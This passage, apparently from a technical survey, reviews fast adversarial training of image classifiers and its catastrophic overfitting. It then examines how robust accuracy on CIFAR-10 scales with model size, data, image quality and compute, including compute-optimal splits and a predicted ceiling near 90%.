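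A random start therefore only postpones the problem. In the same study, it raised the largest perturbation limit at which one-step training worked on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at higher limits than plain FGSM. The problem also returns with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that switching to PGD for a few batches could rescue a collapsing network.

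### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a weighted penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. This pushes the loss to be nearly linear within the limit, so that one step stays accurate. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it prevented collapse at limits up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Because the penalty depends on gradients, training has to differentiate through a gradient computation. This made it three times slower than FGSM, or about six times slower than ordinary training, compared with eleven times for ten-step PGD.

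de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a remedy that adds no passes at all. Their N-FGSM draws the starting noise from a range twice as wide as the limit, takes one step of size ε and does not clip the result. Clipping can undo much of the attack. If a pixel starts at +14/255, an 8/255 step takes it to +22/255 or +6/255, depending on the sign of the gradient. After clipping to 8/255, these become +8/255 and +6/255, so the gradient hardly affects where the pixel ends up.

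N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the compute. At a perturbation limit of 10/255, where the robust accuracy of fast training had fallen to zero, N-FGSM kept 41.6%. Its perturbations are larger than those of fast training, so perturbation length can't fully explain collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss stayed smooth around the images, much as with GradAlign, and suggested that strong noise has a similar smoothing effect. Ten-step PGD still gave higher robust accuracy, and its lead grew as the limit increased.

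### One-step methods in 2026

Most of the original papers used different schedules and attacks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained 18-layer residual networks with more than twenty methods, using the same settings for each, for 100 epochs and without extra data. The table shows some of its AutoAttack accuracies and training times. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small images in 200 classes, and LIET is a one-step method that Pan and others published in 2025. The PGD row uses a running average of the weights.

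| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44.3% | 33 min | 13.5% | 138 min |
| Fast | 43.1% | 32 min | 16.3% | 135 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 94 min | 17.9% | 599 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 min | 18.8% | 136 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 43 min | 19.9% | 191 min |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 117 min | 19.8% | 476 min |

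On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than the multi-step training it was meant to replace. Fast training varied widely on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs. Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD. This holds most clearly against PGD without averaged weights, which reached only 44.3% on CIFAR-10. With averaging, PGD still led every one-step method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, though by less than half a point.

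Pan's later method closes most of the remaining gap. It penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and after each epoch it tests the network with ten-step PGD on held-out images. If accuracy on this test is more than 8 points below its best so far, the method replaces the weights with their running average. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack and took about an hour each, while PGD training took two hours. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The method scored 27.2% on CIFAR-100 and 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly above PGD training with averaged weights on both, and the reset never triggered on either dataset.

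### Collapse in larger networks

Both 2026 comparisons used only 18-layer networks, so they don't test the effect of network size. The evidence on size comes mostly from side experiments in papers on other topics, and it suggests that wider convolutional networks collapse more easily.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

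Among networks of practical size, three studies point the same way:

- He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, saw collapse earlier in WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual width, than in ResNet-18.
- Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, prevent collapse by setting the smallest gradient entries to zero before the attack step. A 34-layer network of the same width needed a stronger setting than ResNet-18. It was also more accurate and more robust once trained, but training took about five times as long.
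- De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM's default noise was enough for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at every limit they tried, but not for WideResNet-28-10 at 16/255, where they had to double it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the defaults failed at 12/255 for the smaller network and already at 10/255 for the wider one.

Different settings solved the problem in the last two cases, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from reusing settings chosen for small networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in adversarial training generally, in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, and recommend stronger regularization for wider networks. With the same regularization strength, wider networks were more accurate on clean images, but their predictions were less stable under attack. Retuning does not always work, though. De Jorge and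 colleagues could not find a competitive GradAlign setting for WideResNet-28-10 on SVHN at limits of 6/255 and above.

Results from single runs can also be misleading. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw collapse with a random start but not with plain FGSM, while de Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse. Neither group could run many repetitions at that scale.

### Vision transformers

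*Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) has the broadest comparison of model sizes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. The paper applied fast training to 19 of these models from five families on ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255 and the same settings for every model.

In three families (ViT, CaiT and LeViT), robust accuracy fell as the models grew. The large CaiT-S36 did worse than the small CaiT-XXS24, and its robustness declined partway through training while the small model's kept rising. Repeated runs of the same model were unstable, and accuracy sometimes dropped to zero. Swin-Base, a large model that restricts attention to local windows, trained steadily, so size alone doesn't determine whether fast training fails. Wu, Gu and colleagues did not retune the settings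 for each model, so better settings might have helped the large ones.

Small transformers may be less prone to collapse than convolutional networks. *SORA* (2026) reports one-step training of ViT-Small on CIFAR-10 and other small datasets. Its measure of how well the attack fits the loss surface stayed near 1 for the transformer but could drop to about 0.7 for residual networks. The experiments used one model size and no ImageNet training, so they don't contradict the failures of large transformers.

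Wu, Gu and colleagues also reduced the compute for each pass by dropping patches. In ViT-Base, one layer takes about 7 × 10^6 × p + 1.5 × 10^3 × p² operations for p patches. With 200 patches, the first term is 1.4 billion and the second only 60 million, so compute falls almost in proportion to the number of patches dropped. Dropping patches at random stabilized training but lowered the final robust accuracy. They therefore dropped the patches that received the least attention at each layer, since these should matter least for the attack's gradient. Training this way took 65% as long as fast training and kept robust accuracy about the same or improved it. At test time the model uses every patch.

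### Whether the saving survives at larger sizes

Using one attack step reduces the compute per update by the same factor at every model size, about 5.5 when counting full backward passes, as long as larger networks need no extra protection against collapse. If they need GradAlign, the factor falls to about 1.8. Researchers have since used one-step attacks in web-scale pretraining of much larger vision models, but none of the comparisons above measures how many images or FLOPs networks of different sizes need to reach the same robust accuracy.

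Shafahi and colleagues came closest, with free training of three residual networks on ImageNet at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 31.8% with 50 layers, 34.3% with 101 and 36.0% with 152, and the two deeper networks took 1.7 and 2.4 times as long to train as the first. The 152-layer network came within 0.4 points of a 50-layer network trained with two-step PGD, in about 7,200 minutes instead of 10,400. In this case, free training of a larger network was a better use of time than two-step PGD training of a smaller one. But they reported only final accuracies, so it is unknown whether the 152-layer network reached 31.8% in the first 42% of its training, as it would have needed to do to use less compute than the 50-layer network with free training.

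## Model size and compute on CIFAR-10 with limited data

Shafahi and colleagues compared networks of three depths using a single training recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues varied model size along with most of the other choices in adversarial training, and related robust accuracy to the compute each run used. They concluded that more compute improves robustness much less than it improves ordinary accuracy. All their experiments used CIFAR-10 with at most about a million training images, so the data did not grow with the networks.

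### The 320 training runs

The networks were WideResNets in four sizes, from WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the usual width) with 36 million parameters to WideResNet-70-16 with 266 million. For each size, Debenedetti and colleagues varied five other choices:

- the loss, either the original adversarial training loss or TRADES
- the number of attack steps in training: 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10
- the activation function, either ReLU or the smoother GELU
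- the schedule, either 100 epochs or 400 epochs with a running average of the weights
- the data, either CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone or the same images plus one million synthetic ones

These choices allow 4 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 combinations, and they trained 320 models. Their compute totals exclude generating the synthetic images, because this takes little compute compared with training and many runs can share the same images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

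The run with the most compute used about 160 times as much as the run with the least. Model size accounts for a factor of 7.4, attack steps for 5.5 (eleven forward and backward passes per update instead of two) and the training schedule for 4. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the range comes from stronger attacks and longer training, so plotting accuracy against compute in this sweep does not isolate the effect of model size.

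### The fitted power law

Debenedetti and colleagues divided the range of compute into 19 equal bins, took the run with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted a power law to these best runs:

accuracy = C × FLOPs^α

The fit gave α = 0.01 and C = 50.86, with accuracy in percent. Its R² was 0.76, so the curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the best runs.

Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A model with 60% robust accuracy would reach 61.4% with ten times the compute and 62.8% with a hundred times. Electricity use and carbon emissions grew as compute to the power of 0.95, so ten times the compute multiplies them by about nine.

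The exponent has only one significant digit, so any value from 0.005 to 0.015 would round to 0.01. This rounding has little effect on the prediction for a single tenfold increase in compute, which would take 60% to between 60.7% and 62.1%, but it has a large effect on extrapolation. Going from 60% to 70% would take 5 million times the compute with an exponent of 0.01, but 29,000 times with 0.015.

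### The unit of compute

Changing the unit, such as from FLOPs to trillions of FLOPs, changes C but not the exponent. But calculating an accuracy from C requires knowing the unit, which Debenedetti and colleagues do not state. One can narrow down the unit by estimating how much compute their runs used.

The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* multiplies the compute per example by the number of epochs and the number of examples per epoch. With K attack steps and full backward passes, the compute per example is 3(K + 1) forward passes. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the cheapest run processes 5 million images and the most expensive 20 million:

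cheapest: 10.5 × 10^9 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOPs

most expensive: 77.6 × 10^9 × 3 × 11 × 20 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^19 FLOPs

With these values in plain FLOPs, the fitted formula gives accuracies of 76% and 80%, which can't be right because the best of the 320 models reached 60.14%. Even an exponent of 0.005 would give 62% to 64%. In trillions of FLOPs, the formula gives 58% to 61%, which agrees with the best run. Billions would also fit if the unrounded exponent were about 0.0075. Trillions seem more likely, but C is unreliable for predicting accuracy levels, although ratios such as the factor of 1.023 don't depend on C.

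### How much the exponent can show

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the exponent relating it to compute is hard to compare between tasks. If an ordinary classifier improves from 95% to 97.5% with ten times the compute, it halves its errors, yet its exponent is only 0.011. With the same exponent and increase in compute, a model with 60% robust accuracy reduces its errors only from 40% to about 38.6%. The evidence for slow progress is therefore this small reduction in errors, since an exponent of 0.01 does not establish it alone. Debenedetti and colleagues' sweep contains no ordinary training runs, so they rely on earlier work for the claim that ordinary training scales better.

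A power law also has no upper limit, so it must eventually stop describing accuracy. The sweep is too narrow to show where. Fitted accuracy rises by only about 3 points across it. A straight line against the logarithm of compute, or a curve that levels off just beyond the largest run, could fit about as well.

Errors in single runs are large compared with this rise. Debenedetti and colleagues trained each configuration once and give no confidence intervals. They also tried to reproduce a 2021 result by Gowal and others, whose WideResNet-70-16, trained with a million synthetic images, reached 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same settings they got 59.92%, and repeated checks of the code and settings did not close the gap. By their power law, gaining 3.7 points takes about 375 times as much compute, which is more than the whole range of the sweep. They suggest that the published methods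 are sensitive to small changes in the training setup. If a missing detail lowered the accuracy of large networks more than that of small ones, the exponent would be too low, but a single failed reproduction can't show whether this happened.

### A fixed supply of images

In the longest runs without synthetic data, the network trains on each of the 50,000 images 400 times. Adding the synthetic images lowers the average to about 19 times per image.

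A fixed dataset can hide the benefit of a larger network. Suppose that robust error is 40%, made up of 20 points that scaling cannot remove, 5 from the network's limited size and 15 from the shortage of images. Even an infinitely large network would then reach only 65% robust accuracy. If the dataset grew as well, accuracy could approach 80%. A sweep that enlarges only the network would produce a very small exponent in either case.

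The sweep offers some evidence for this. Debenedetti and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on 70% of the runs to predict AutoAttack accuracy from a run's settings, and the trees predicted the other 30% well. The most predictive settings were synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters. Without synthetic data, accuracy varied widely with the loss and weight averaging, but adding it made these choices matter less and model size matter more. They also report that accuracy rose faster with compute in the runs that used synthetic data.

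However, the good predictions on held-out runs do not show that the result holds for larger networks. Those runs were new combinations of settings that had each appeared in the training data, and decision trees generally predict the same value for any input above the largest one in that data.

A run outside the sweep is a better test of the power law. From the best result of 60.14%, the power law predicts about 62% at roughly 10^21 FLOPs, twenty times the compute of the most compute-intensive run. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% with slightly more compute than that, but they also increased the data along with the model and used better synthetic images. The power law thus describes the gains from compute under the sweep's recipes and limited data, and greatly underestimates the gains possible when the data improve too.

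The broader claim that training compute alone is not enough has held up better. Howe and colleagues cite both studies as concluding that scale is not a full solution in computer vision. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that compute at test time can add a good deal of robustness if training has prepared the model to use it, but most of the models tested were small.

### Dividing compute between depth and width

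Each of the four WideResNets in the sweep also has the same depth and width in all three of its stages, which fixes how it divides its compute among them. The stages process an image in turn, and its height and width are halved at the start of the second and third. A stage's depth is its number of blocks of layers, and its width is the multiple of the standard number of channels. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) varied the depth and width of these stages across more than 1,200 trained networks.

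Huang and colleagues first tried 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths. Networks with the same compute differed considerably in robust accuracy, depending on how their blocks and channels were distributed. The most robust networks had fewer blocks and narrower layers in the third stage. The rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width. They call neither correlation substantial, although 0.56 is moderate by most standards.

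They used the best networks to derive a rule with three ratios. The depths of the three stages are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, their widths are in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1, and the ratio of total depth to total width is 7 : 3. They found the last ratio by varying depth's share of the sum of total depth and total width between 30% and 95% at fixed compute. Robust accuracy rose until the share reached about 70% and then fell quickly.

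The smallest network built by the rule has depths of 14, 14 and 7 and widths of 5, 7 and 3. The depths total 35 and the widths total 15, so depth's share of the combined total is exactly 70%. The standard networks are much too shallow for their width by this rule. WideResNet-28-10 has four blocks and a width of 10 in every stage, so its depths total 12, its widths total 30, and depth's share is 29%. The share for WideResNet-70-16 is 41%.

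Huang and colleagues combined the rule with a redesigned block to make four networks, RobustResNet-A1 to A4. They trained these and the WideResNets in the same way, using TRADES with ten-step PGD for 100 epochs and no extra images. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Compute budget (multiply-adds per image) | WideResNet | Parameters | Robust accuracy | RobustResNet | Parameters | Robust accuracy |
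|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 28-10 | 36.5M | 51.7% | A1 | 19.2M | 54.4% |
| 10 billion | 34-12 | 66.5M | 52.0% | A2 | 39.0M | 55.5% |
| 20 billion | 46-14 | 128M | 52.6% | A3 | 75.9M | 55.8% |
| 40 billion | 70-16 | 267M | 52.8% | A4 | 147M | 56.3% |

Huang and colleagues report the budgets as FLOPs for one forward pass. They list 5.2 billion for WideResNet-28-10, while Debenedetti and colleagues list 10.5 billion for the same network. The figures differ because Debenedetti and colleagues used DeepSpeed's *Flops Profiler*, which counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while Huang and colleagues evidently count them as one.

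All eight networks had the same schedule and attack, so their training compute is proportional to the compute of one forward pass. The table therefore isolates the effect of size better than the 320-model sweep, which also varied attack strength and training time. From the smallest WideResNet to the largest, compute rises by a factor of 7.5 and robust accuracy rises by 1.1 points. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.011, almost the same as the sweep's 0.01. For the RobustResNets, the exponent is 0.017. Their better architecture raises the whole curve by about 3 points and makes it somewhat steeper, but the curve is still very flat on a fixed dataset.

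Architecture had a larger effect than size within this range. RobustResNet-A1 is more robust than WideResNet-70-16, with about a fourteenth of the parameters and less than a seventh of the compute. Accuracy still rises with size within each family, so comparing only these two networks would give the false impression that smaller models are more robust.

### The redesigned block and the depth rule

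The gains in the table come from two changes, the new block and the new proportions. The block narrows the number of channels before its main convolution and widens it again after, splits that convolution into smaller ones, and rescales the channels in a way that suits adversarial training. Huang and colleagues report that the new proportions alone add about 2 points to standard WideResNets and the block alone adds about 3.

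The gains from the new block and the depth rule overlap. Under a 40-step gradient attack, a standard WideResNet-70-16 has 54.5% robust accuracy. With the new block and the old proportions, it reaches 57.8% with 270 million parameters. RobustResNet-A4, which has both changes, reaches 57.9% with 147 million parameters and the same compute. At this size, adding the depth rule to the new block saves parameters but barely improves robust accuracy.

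### Parameters and compute as measures of size

The saving in parameters brings no saving in compute because of how convolutional networks are built. A convolution's parameter count grows with the square of its number of channels, and its compute is the parameter count times the number of image positions where it is applied. In a WideResNet, the third stage has four times as many channels as the first, so each of its blocks has about 16 times the parameters. But the image is by then a quarter as high and a quarter as wide, so it has a sixteenth of the positions, and the compute per block is about the same.

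The third stage of WideResNet-28-10 holds about three quarters of the parameters but uses about a third of the compute. The depth rule shrinks this stage and shifts compute to the first two stages, which have few parameters. As a result, the RobustResNets use about 270 multiply-adds per parameter for each image, compared with about 145 for the WideResNets.

Comparing models by parameter count can hide differences in compute. RobustResNet-A2 and WideResNet-28-10 have nearly the same number of parameters, 39 million and 36.5 million, and A2 is 3.8 points more robust, but it also takes twice the compute. RobustResNet-A1, which matches WideResNet-28-10 in compute, is 2.8 points more robust. Compute per image grows in proportion to N within each of these families, but the constant differs between them. A scaling exponent measured across a mixture of architectures could therefore reflect the change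 in design as much as the change in size.

Training methods and extra data can also matter more than model size. In the 100-epoch runs, going from RobustResNet-A1 to A4 added 1.9 points and took nearly eight times the compute. A 400-epoch schedule with weight averaging raised A4's result from 56.3% to 61.1% without extra images. Huang and colleagues' best result with 500,000 additional images was 63.7%.

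## Compute-optimal model and dataset sizes on CIFAR-10

The 320-model sweep enlarged networks but kept the number of images almost fixed, so it couldn't show what additional compute achieves when the data grow as well. Bartoldson and colleagues varied model size, the number of images and image quality, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss under attack from all three. It also gives the number of images and FLOPs that a model of any size needs to reach a fixed loss, a comparison the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments did not allow.

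### Synthetic images and their quality

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues trained on synthetic images from three generators. These generators turn random noise into an image over several steps. Fewer steps give worse images, so they made five datasets of different quality by running one generator, EDM, with 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps. The other two generators, PFGM++ and DG, produced the best images.

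They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts each real and synthetic image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean and covariance of these features between the two sets. FID is 0 if the means and covariances match and rises as they diverge. The EDM datasets had FIDs from 35.54 (5 steps) to 1.82 (20 steps). The PFGM++ images had an FID of 1.76 and the DG images 1.65.

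The eight networks were WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Each was trained separately on 5, 10 and 30 million images from each of the seven datasets, and on 70 and 100 million images from each of the four largest. One more run on 300 million images brought the total to 233 combinations of model and data. Every run used ten-step PGD, with the learning rate and batch size tuned to the size of the dataset.

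A network normally trained on each image only once, so D is both the number of unique images and the number of images processed. Some interrupted runs resumed in a new random order and repeated a few images, but a comparison showed no noticeable effect.

### The loss formula

The formula has three terms:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

L is the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test images after a 40-step PGD attack, so it reflects performance on both clean and attacked images. The first term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the second is the loss due to the limited number of training images. E′ is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training images of the same quality.

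Image quality affects B′ and E′. With the constants from the paper's appendix, the formula becomes:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B′/D^0.23 + E′

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

For a network of 267 million parameters trained on 100 million DG images, the three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, which add up to about 0.73. A straight line fitted to the experiments converts this loss to accuracy under the same attack:

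accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The result here is 71%. E′ makes up more than three quarters of the loss, and neither a larger model nor more images can reduce it.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the five basic constants to the DG runs and the two quality exponents to three of the EDM datasets. The formula then accurately predicted the losses on two held-out datasets, PFGM++ and six-step EDM. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54.

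The theorems do not show whether the error due to scarce data rises with model size, and the formula assumes it does not. B′ does not depend on N, so in the formula extra images reduce the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one.

On large datasets of good images, the small networks had higher losses than the formula predicts. The fit therefore excludes the 12 of 40 DG runs that trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images. Including these runs barely changed the constants, but the deviation suggests that small networks need even more images than the formula implies.

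### Why the constant is 7,822

Total training compute in these experiments was

FLOPs ≈ 7,822 × N × D

with an error of at most 1% in every run. The corresponding constant for ordinary training of language models is 6, about 1,300 times smaller.

Adversarial training accounts for a factor of 9 (27 forward passes per image instead of 3). The rest comes from convolution, which applies each weight at many positions in the image. In a WideResNet, weights in the first stage work at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, those in the second at 256 and those in the third at 64. The stages hold roughly 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21 of the parameters, so the average number of positions per weight is

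(1 × 1,024 + 4 × 256 + 16 × 64) / 21 ≈ 146

Each use takes two operations, so the total is 27 × 146 × 2, or about 7,900, within roughly 1% of the measured constant.

The constant excludes the compute used to generate the images. That compute rises with the number of images, so including it would shift the best choice towards larger models trained on fewer images.

### The best split between model size and images

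With a fixed compute budget, a model that is 1% larger can train on about 1% fewer images. The larger model lowers the first term of the loss by about 0.24%, and the smaller dataset raises the second by about 0.23%. The split is compute-optimal when the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B′/D^β

Replacing D with FLOPs/(7,822 × N) and solving gives the optimal sizes:

N ∝ FLOPs^(β/(α+β))

D ∝ FLOPs^(α/(α+β))

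Because α and β are almost equal, both exponents are close to a half. Bartoldson and colleagues report 0.48 for model size and 0.52 for the number of images. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is about 9 times as large and trains on about 11 times as many images. The 2022 Chinchilla study found nearly the same rule for ordinary training of language models.

For DG images and a budget of 2 × 10^20 FLOPs, the published constants give an optimal model size of about 91 million parameters and an optimal dataset size of about 280 million images. These figures are approximate because small rounding errors in the exponents change them substantially.

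The exponents also depend on how they are estimated. Bartoldson and colleagues tried a method that does not assume the three-term formula, fitting power laws to the model and dataset sizes of the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. For PFGM++ images, this gave exponents of 0.56 for model size and 0.43 for the number of images, so with 100 times the compute, the model would grow 13 times larger instead of 9. For perfect images, a more complex formula that allows for overfitting to poor images gave 0.47 and 0.53. By every method, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it trained on.

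### Why poor images favour larger models

Poor images raise the loss floor E′ but lower B′. With 100 million DG images, the data term of the loss is 0.109 and the floor is 0.561. With the same number of six-step EDM images, which have an FID of 14.26, the data term is 0.067 and the floor is 0.742. The total loss is higher with the EDM images, but adding more of them would reduce it less, probably because the generator's errors are systematic and do not average out over a larger dataset.

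The term for model size is the same in both cases, so with poor images, extra compute helps more when used for a larger model than for a larger dataset. At a fixed compute budget, the calculated optimal model for six-step EDM images is 2.8 times as large as the one for DG images and trains on 2.8 times fewer images.

In the three-term formula, image quality shifts the split between model size and number of images by the same factor at every compute budget. The estimates from the best runs suggest that quality also changes the exponents. For the lowest-quality images, the exponents were 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for the number of images. With 100 times the compute, the optimal model would then be 29 times larger, but the optimal number of images would be only 3.5 times larger.

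### Images and compute needed at each model size

To compare models of different sizes at equal robustness, one can hold L fixed, change N and solve for D. Starting from the compute-optimal split, a model r times as large needs the number of images multiplied by

( 1 + (β/α) × (1 − r^−α) )^(−1/β)

For r = 2, this is (1 + 0.958 × 0.153)^(−4.35), or about 0.55. A model twice the optimal size therefore reaches the same loss with 45% fewer images. But each image takes twice as much compute, so the total is 2 × 0.55 = 1.10 times the optimal FLOPs.

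The table applies this to a loss of 0.73, which corresponds to about 71% robust accuracy, with DG images.

| Parameters | Size relative to optimum | Images needed | Images relative to optimum | FLOPs relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 1/4 | 2.2 billion | 7.9 | 1.97 |
| 46 million | 1/2 | 640 million | 2.3 | 1.14 |
| 91 million | 1 | 280 million | 1 | 1 |
| 182 million | 2 | 155 million | 0.55 | 1.10 |
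| 364 million | 4 | 99 million | 0.35 | 1.41 |

Larger models need fewer images throughout the table, but they need less compute only up to 91 million parameters. Beyond that size, doubling the parameters doubles the compute per image but reduces the number of images needed by less than half, so total compute rises.

If the number of images needed falls with model size N as N^−a, total compute falls as the model grows only when a exceeds 1. The exponent a is about 1.8 between the first two rows of the table, 1.2 between the next two, then 0.86 and finally 0.65. At the optimal size a equals 1, so a small change in size there barely changes total compute.

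The savings in images also have a limit, because increasing model size does not reduce the data term. Even an infinitely large model would need about 15 million images to reach this target. A model with fewer than about 5 million parameters could not reach it with any number of images. The runs used to fit the formula had at most 316 million parameters and 100 million images, so every row of the table is an extrapolation. The last row exceeds that range only slightly, but the first needs 22 times as many images.

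Even for one dataset and one attack, whether a larger model saves compute depends on the target robust accuracy. A model with 182 million parameters is twice the compute-optimal size for 71% robust accuracy, but slightly below the optimal size for 73%, which is about 200 million.

Training a model below the optimal size can still make sense because a model half the size takes half as much compute to run. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the model takes about 10% more training compute, while the published constants give 14%.

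### Tests at larger budgets

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the law by training several more networks close to the predicted optimum. They compared them with a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. They used the law to choose a network of 79 million parameters, which could train on about 3.4 times as many images with the same training compute. This network reached 71.59% and uses less than a third as much compute as the WideResNet to classify an image.

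The better split explains only part of this gain. The 2023 network trained on 50 million synthetic images from EDM, while the smaller one trained on 300 million from three generators. For images of equal quality, the formula predicts that the change in split would add about 0.4 points, but the observed gain was 0.9. Fresh and slightly better images probably account for much of the rest.

Another result fits the formula more closely. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the accuracy of the 2023 network with 20% fewer training FLOPs. The formula gives a reduction of 20% to 24% for a network of optimal size relative to the 2023 network, depending on whether the optimum is estimated at 91 million or 79 million parameters.

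Their most robust network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, and used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The published constants predict 73.6% under the 40-step PGD attack, which usually corresponds to about 72.6% under AutoAttack. The network scored about one percentage point higher, perhaps because one in eight of its training images was a real CIFAR-10 image.

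Real images are not essential, however. A network trained only on 300 million synthetic images, each seen once, reached 71.7%. The generators had learned from CIFAR-10, so the synthetic images added variety but no new photographs.

### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Because E′ does not shrink with N or D, the formula implies that robust accuracy levels off below 100%. With perfect synthetic images, meaning an FID of 0, E′ is 0.48 and the predicted ceiling is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48, or about 90%. With DG images, the predicted ceiling is about 84%.

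The table shows the accuracy that the published constants predict for compute-optimal training, measured under the 40-step PGD attack.

| Training FLOPs | DG images (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73% | 78% |
| 10^23 | 78% | 83% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 86% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
| No limit | 84% | 90% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the loss above the floor, so each increase helps less than the one before. At 10^21 FLOPs, replacing DG images with perfect ones would add 4.5 points of accuracy, slightly more than the 4.4 points from a hundredfold increase in compute with DG images, but nobody knows how to make perfect images.

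Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024, or about 700 million times the compute of their best network. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the curve approaches its ceiling without reaching it and the compute required depends heavily on how close to the ceiling is considered sufficient. Using the published constants, accuracy would be about one point below the ceiling at 10^30 FLOPs and about two and a half points below it at 10^27 FLOPs.

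The 90% ceiling is an extrapolation, since the best network reached 74%. It assumes that the fitted floor is accurate, that the effect of FID continues down to 0, and that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy holds at much lower losses than anyone has observed. The more complex formula gives a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which would lower the ceiling to 87%. A better training method or architecture could also change the constants.

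### Attacked images that people misclassify

A ceiling below 100% might come from a flaw in the formula, or it might mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research group and GPT-4 chose one of the ten classes for each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the original images too.

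The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, 25 points lower than on the originals. GPT-4 was right on 44%. If the people had also correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called an image valid if at least two of the four participants chose the correct class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most participants chose the same wrong class, because the attack had created what looked like a different animal or object. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognise.

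For the 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set, changes within the 8/255 limit may alter the correct answer. Leaving these images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The human estimate of 90.46% is close to the predicted ceiling of 90%. The study shows that the benchmark contains invalid images, but it cannot confirm that the ceiling is at 90%. It had only three participants, all from the research group, and it assumed perfect human performance on the images they did not classify. The attacks were also aimed at the network, not the participants. Another network would face different attacked images, and the share of invalid ones could rise as networks improve, because earlier experiments had found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often.

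Training can produce invalid images too. In one example, the ten-step training attack turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label remained "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training but did not measure how common they are or how much they affect the loss.

### The record and the law in 2026

The 73.71% network still leads the 2026 CIFAR-10 ranking of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, and the 79-million-parameter network is third. A modified version of the leading network is second. It uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features after training. The modified network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse.

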